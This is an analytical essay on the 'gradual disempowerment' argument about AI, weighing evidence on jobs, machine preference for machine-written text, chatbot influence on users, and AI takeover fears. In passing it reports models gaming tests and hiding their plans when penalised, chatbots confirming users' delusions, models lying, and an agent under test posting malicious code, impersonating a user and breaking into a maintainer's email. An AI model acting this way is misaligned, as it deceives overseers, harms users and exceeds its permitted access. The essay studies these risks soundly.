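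A European government in this position would resemble an oil state before the nationalisations, when foreign companies kept the profits. It would be short of money and have no independent income to free it from depending on its citizens. It might still close clinics, but the reason would be that it couldn't afford them. The oil comparison would work only if governments first taxed AI companies much more heavily or took them over, as oil states did with their oil fields. The model leaves out how governments would respond to their deficits, and an obvious response would be to tax capital more heavily.

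In another respect, oil states probably understate the danger, because oil cannot replace soldiers, police and officials, and AI could.

Kulveit and colleagues' second historical argument is that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and that this was a substantial reason both countries became democracies two generations later. The Soviet Union is a counterexample, since it educated nearly everyone and remained a dictatorship for about seventy years. In one of the works they cite, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues instead that rulers expanded primary schooling after civil wars because they feared another rebellion and wanted to teach obedience. This supports Mowshowitz's view that the threat of rebellion matters more than taxation.

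### Young workers and freelance projects

The 2025 argument also requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work. The best-known evidence on this comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a paper they first released in August 2025. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

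They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

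Companies opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The gap is widest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where people use AI to help them do the task themselves, employment has been flat or has grown. Drago and Laine expected replacement to begin this way, with fewer jobs for graduates. The pattern also fits the 2025 paper's prediction that employers would stop investing in human skills before machines could fully replace them.

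It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Some economists rejected that explanation when the first version appeared. Rising interest rates were an obvious alternative, since they also discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains after they account for interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

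AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster than the employment gap. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released in November 2026, that model scored 41.3%, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. The three other models compared with it scored between about 18% and 21%.

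A freelance project is easier to hand over to a machine than a whole job is, because the client has already decided what to ask for and will check the result. An employee also has to notice when the client has asked for the wrong thing. A score of 41.3% on projects therefore doesn't mean that machines could do 41.3% of jobs, but it does make it hard to argue that they will be unable to replace most remote workers. The payroll data end five months before this score.

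Both findings support the premise, shared by Critch and the 2025 authors, that companies will be able to run with far fewer people. They do not help decide between the two accounts, because employment figures would look the same whether companies had served people because they needed them or because they feared people would stop them.

### Machines that prefer machine writing

Kulveit and colleagues expected machines to favour culture that is easy for machines to understand and pass on. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), who included Kulveit, came close to testing this in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own descriptions of the same items. The models were then shown a human-written and a model-written description and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include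 in a literature review or which film to buy. Both descriptions were of the same item, so only the writing could affect the choice.

The table shows how often models and human judges preferred the description when GPT-4 had written it.

| Item | Models chose GPT-4's text | Human judges chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

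Comparing the models with people helps test whether GPT-4 simply writes better descriptions. If it does, people should choose its descriptions about as often as the models do. The rates differ sharply for products, but for films described by the older GPT-3.5 they are nearly equal, at 56% for models and 57% for people. There were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, and so small a group could easily share a taste that most shoppers lack.

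Models also tend to choose by position, which can hide how strongly they prefer machine writing. Suppose a model picks whichever description comes first 80% of the time, and in the remaining cases prefers machine writing 90% of the time. If the researchers show every pair in both orders, the model will appear to prefer machine writing only 58% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. In the runs that recorded position, models typically decided about 40% of the items by order alone, but the main result still held.

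Żatuchin also asked whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The estimated preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and a five-point preference would almost certainly have shown up in the data. The models therefore seem to favor machine writing in general. This is partly good news for human sellers, because a description polished by any of these models should appeal to the others too. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of such help a "gate tax", which people would have to pay before machines judged their work fairly.

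This result fits the 2025 paper's claims about culture better than it fits anything in Christiano's post. It would also give Critch's automated companies a reason besides speed to deal with one another. But an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), came out six months before the January 2025 paper, so the finding is not really new evidence. It also concerns models that developers have since replaced, and those models were choosing between descriptions that people had asked for. Nobody has yet shown that an idea can spread among machines after people have lost interest in it.

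Machines can change culture even when people do the writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested whether language models shifted the opinions in people's posts on disputed subjects when asked to improve the posts. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every subject tested, including feminism, except atheism. Putting increasingly conservative text before the request weakened the shift in favour of abortion and even reversed it, so whoever writes a model's hidden instructions could influence what thousands of users appear to believe. Christiano's and Critch's accounts also include this danger.

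### When approval is the proxy

In January 2026, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", and researchers at Anthropic published a study of how people use the company's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen.

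Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

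In some conversations, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that they were right, and treated coincidences as proof. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner. A few users later said they regretted sending them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief, or had sent a message and regretted it, appeared in well under 0.1% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back to tell it.

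Another Claude model did the grading. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. This measure counts it as agreement when a person rates a case moderate and the model rates it severe, so the rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations where users had left feedback. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving feedback.

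Despite its subject and authors, the study supports Christiano's 2019 mechanism more than the 2025 one. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that could disempower them. But according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Disempowerment patterns*, they tended to give poor ratings when they seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Approval in the moment is therefore a proxy that can differ from what people want, much as reported crime can differ from actual crime.

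Developers also train models on such approval. They often build a second model to predict which answers people will like, and use its predictions as the training score. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. The score can therefore reward disempowering answers, but the test doesn't show how much of Claude's behaviour came from that score.

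There is stronger evidence that models learn to exploit a score. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model they were training on programming tasks had learned to make the automated tests pass without writing code that worked. Its written reasoning included plans to do this. Penalising the model for such plans, a repair of the kind Christiano described, mainly taught it to look honest. It often went on cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

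The 2025 paper also predicts that AI will pursue bad rewards more effectively than people do, so these results are consistent with it, but its main argument does not depend on them.

### The measurement nobody has made

The central claim of the 2025 argument is that an institution will serve people less if AI reduces its need for them. Nobody has yet shown this happening. The evidence about jobs, machine preferences and chatbots tests only other steps in the argument.

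Several projects try to measure something close to disempowerment. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes tracking how power shifts among the groups that build AI or live with its effects. A LessWrong post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that many proposed measures fail to separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a survey of how often courts use AI would count a judge who uses it to read ten times as much evidence the same as a judge who signs whatever ruling it drafts.

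Other researchers have built models instead. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year as they come to rely on AI. The figure comes from research on other matters, such as how much knowledge companies lose when they outsource work. At 8% a year, capacity would halve in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%. Capacity would halve in about 23 years at the lowest rate and about four at the highest, a range too wide for a government to judge from the model whether the problem is urgent.

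In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend two checks that organisations could carry out directly. One is to track over the years how many of the participants whose agreement is enough to settle a decision are human. The other is to test whether the organisation could return to human decision-making if it had to, which means keeping people who still know how. Both checks would show whether people had lost influence inside an institution, but not whether it had begun to treat people outside it worse.

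A direct test would have to separate the effect of an institution needing people less from the effect of it having less money. Suppose AI replaces most office workers in twenty towns, and their councils cut spending on adult education from £100 to £80 per resident. In twenty similar towns without much automation, spending falls from £100 to £95. The extra £15 cut could reflect a failure of implicit alignment or the automated towns' loss of tax revenue. To tell which, researchers would need to study automated towns where the national government had replaced all the lost revenue. If those councils made the same cuts, it would be hard to attribute them to lost revenue, and the 2025 argument would have its first direct support.

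The closest evidence is about employers, and it shows no such effect so far. In the ADP data, companies hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not cut base pay, as they might have if they needed those workers much less. But base pay is only one part of how an employer treats people, and the records cover a period when most institutions needed people almost as much as they had in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues would not expect much to have changed yet, so the result is only slight evidence against their argument.

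## Whether the argument spread because fear of takeover had faded

Gradual disempowerment attracted attention before anyone had shown that institutions treat people worse once they need them less. One suggested explanation is that fear of a takeover had faded. On this account, a machine revolt looked less pressing because chatbots turned out to be polite and cooperative. Researchers who still expected AI to go badly then renamed an older worry and made it their main concern.

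Even if the argument spread because fear of takeover had faded, that doesn't settle whether it is sound or new. Attention to a risk can change while the risk itself stays much the same, as when sales of flood insurance rise after a flood and fall as people forget it.

### Researchers who had become less afraid

Kulveit and colleagues present their idea "in contrast to the abrupt takeover scenarios commonly discussed in AI safety", and argue that humans could lose power without AI systems conspiring to take it. Readers who no longer believed that AI systems would conspire could therefore accept the argument. But writers who still feared a takeover could have drawn the same contrast because they thought other dangers were getting too little attention.

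In 2025, one commenter on LessWrong put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at about 40%. They gave a 20% chance that AI systems would scheme against their developers, and about a 10% chance of a resulting takeover after developers had added safeguards. The 40% also covered extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, including futures in which a few humans rule the rest. The commenter didn't say whether their takeover estimate had once been higher.

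One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion had come to think, over the previous year, that aligning AI well enough to avoid quick extinction would be a little easier. They had also become more worried about gradual disempowerment, but only because they had previously known little about it. They suggested devoting 5–20% of the field's effort to such problems, up from perhaps 1–5%, and most of the rest to preventing extinction.

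The best evidence for the hypothesis is *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025), in which Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that AI systems were learning to do what their developers intended, and compared them to a very clever and rather naive 12-year-old. He cited an experiment in which training a model with a lie detector reduced its lies from 25% to 5%. He also pointed out that models often wrote out their reasoning, and that nobody had found one planning to take over the world.

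Garriga-Alonso then asked what to work on "with some space freed by classic alignment worries". One of his answers was to stop economic incentives from destroying everything of value, and beside it he wrote "Intelligence Curse, Gradual Disempowerment". This matches the hypothesis almost exactly. But gradual disempowerment was only one of several subjects on his list, which also included factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of a permanent dictator.

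According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He assumed no further progress on alignment in the new estimate.

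A change that large could reasonably make someone worry more about slow failure. Zvi Mowshowitz described gradual disempowerment as a danger even in worlds that would have survived the faster disasters, so it matters more if there are more of those worlds. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a takeover at 45%, and thinks that if there is no takeover, humans have a 20% chance of losing control slowly. The overall chance of slow failure is then 20% of the remaining 55%, or 11%. If she lowers her takeover estimate to 5% without learning anything new about slow failure, the chance of slow failure rises to 19%, almost four times the chance of a takeover.

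### The optimism came after the paper

Apart from the two commenters, these people wrote or changed their plans at least ten months after the January 2025 paper. They may have helped the argument spread later, but their optimism can't explain why Kulveit and colleagues wrote the paper.

The newest models of early 2025 were not especially reassuring either. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) looked back at the first models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. He wrote that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. OpenAI had released o1 shortly before the gradual disempowerment paper came out, and the other two models followed within three months of the paper.

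Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had already written in 2022 that he was optimistic, so some researchers were fairly calm well before the paper. By January 2026 he thought alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but he told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet much more capable than people.

His colleague Evan Hubinger had made a similar distinction in late November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. At the beginning of 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from three ways training might go wrong, and he now revisited each.

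| How training might produce a dangerous system | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough by itself | 5–10% | Down to 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a hostile character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that people can easily detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards a system for gaining power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and researchers have hardly met it yet |

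He lowered only the estimate that was already the smallest. His example of the third problem is an AI chief executive, which developers would train to make a business succeed over the long term. The companies in Critch's production web also hand their decisions to such systems. A researcher who worries about automated companies may therefore fear a takeover and a slow failure for partly the same reasons.

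Takeover was also a prominent subject throughout 2025. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone. One of the co-authors was Scott Alexander, who had written about the ascended economy in 2016 and could clearly take both dangers seriously at once. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book about superintelligence called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Between the two publications, Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper at a leading machine learning conference. If fear of takeover had faded enough to make room for an older worry, it had done so only among some researchers, and the change wasn't obvious to anyone following the public debate.

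### What the 2025 authors gave as their reasons

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper, did not say that takeover had become unlikely. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 post, describes a footnote explaining that the paper aims to argue that advances in AI threaten the alignment society has now. That argument is compatible with any view of how likely a takeover is.

In the LessWrong discussion, one co-author disagreed that solving alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment, and said the paper doesn't assume anyone will solve it. Another was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because they thought it makes a takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does. If this co-author is right, people who fear takeover have another reason to study slow failure.

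Kulveit came closest to the mood the hypothesis describes. He wrote in a comment that when current AI systems try to work out what people would want on reflection, the results are sometimes "surprisingly sane", so humanity might be lucky. But he added that researchers still had no good answer for conflicts between people's wishes, and he didn't trust the plan to leave that problem to future AI. David Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, and the forecast of doom he gave Rob Wiblin included both sudden and gradual disasters.

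Some of the authors had also known the argument for years. Kulveit commented on Christiano's post in 2019, and David Krueger wrote a report with Critch in 2020. Researchers surveyed in 2020 already took slow failure seriously, and Critch, Hendrycks and others kept developing related ideas until 2024. Since people worried about slow failure for years while they also feared takeover, the worry doesn't look like a replacement for that fear.

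The vocabulary also overlapped. In his 2023 talk, Christiano used "takeover" as shorthand for "total human disempowerment". In the scenario he considered most likely, AI systems would be designing factories, running investment firms and handling lawsuits before anything went badly wrong. Very few people would understand the most important parts of the economy, and AI systems would do most of the work of catching other AI systems that misbehaved. Christiano thought such a world could still turn out well. But if most of those systems came to want power, he expected them to succeed in taking it, so in his account the gradual handover makes a takeover possible.

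### When the fear came back

If the argument became popular because fear of takeover had faded, interest in it should have fallen when that fear returned. By the autumn of 2026, many people feared a takeover again. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September and warned that humanity might irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, and said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him calling the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

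Christiano then told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

One of Field's examples makes it harder to describe current models as merely nice and naive. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, he writes, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the code was reasonable. The agent also broke into the maintainer's email. A single case can't show how often models behave like this, but Garriga-Alonso had relied heavily on them not doing so.

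Christiano defined takeover broadly in these lectures. In the version that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. That situation could arise slowly or suddenly. But his estimates for the next few years depend on a very rapid rise to superintelligence, so they are warnings about sudden failure and don't support the slower account.

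Gradual disempowerment reached a national audience in the same season. On 19 October 2026 CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The headline suggests that the argument had spread mainly among specialists in the 21 months since the paper. The next day Landymore (2026) reported on the CBS article for Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Landymore's article quotes Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace and who put gradual disempowerment at the very top of his list of worries. It also quotes Kulveit, using words from the 2025 paper.

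The CBS News article opens with the new digital assistants that technology companies keep releasing, and Landymore's opens with students who have ChatGPT do their homework and programmers who ask Claude for code. Neither opens with the good behaviour of AI models. Readers who had watched colleagues hand over their work to AI could find the argument plausible without any view on takeover. However, two articles are a small sample, and editors may have wanted stories about any danger from AI while the subject was in the news. In that case, fear of takeover would have helped the argument to spread.

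In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes another way the two fears can go together. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she wrote that many people there put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and that some of them saw permanently handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man building AI at a large company told her that this wasn't what he would prefer, but it was much better than everyone dying. These are one newcomer's impressions, but they suggest that fear of extinction can make people more willing to give up control.

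At the end of November, researchers still disagreed about how much the niceness of current models reveals about the way far more powerful systems would treat people. Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

### Whether motives can be recovered

Dates and public statements make it fairly clear that fading fear of takeover did not prompt the paper itself. Its authors had known the idea for years or gave other reasons for writing, and the clearest signs of optimism about takeover came later. Their stated reasons may be incomplete, since a researcher may pick a subject partly because colleagues are tired of the old one, and would be unlikely to say so in print.

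Readers' motives are much harder to establish. Garriga-Alonso connected his interest in new problems with his relief about alignment, but few others explained themselves so openly. Mowshowitz explained the earlier lack of interest differently. He had been trying to make a version of the argument "for a while now, with little success", and titled a section of his review "We Finally Have a Good Paper". If many readers felt the same, the argument spread because somebody had finally explained it well and given it a memorable name.

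A survey that asked the same researchers every year could help separate these explanations. They would estimate the chances of takeover and of slow failure, and say when they first read about gradual disempowerment. If the argument spread mainly because fear of takeover had faded, interest should have risen mostly among researchers whose takeover estimates had fallen. If the paper persuaded people, interest should also have risen among those whose takeover estimates had stayed the same. The 2020 survey can't be used for this because it asked each person only once.
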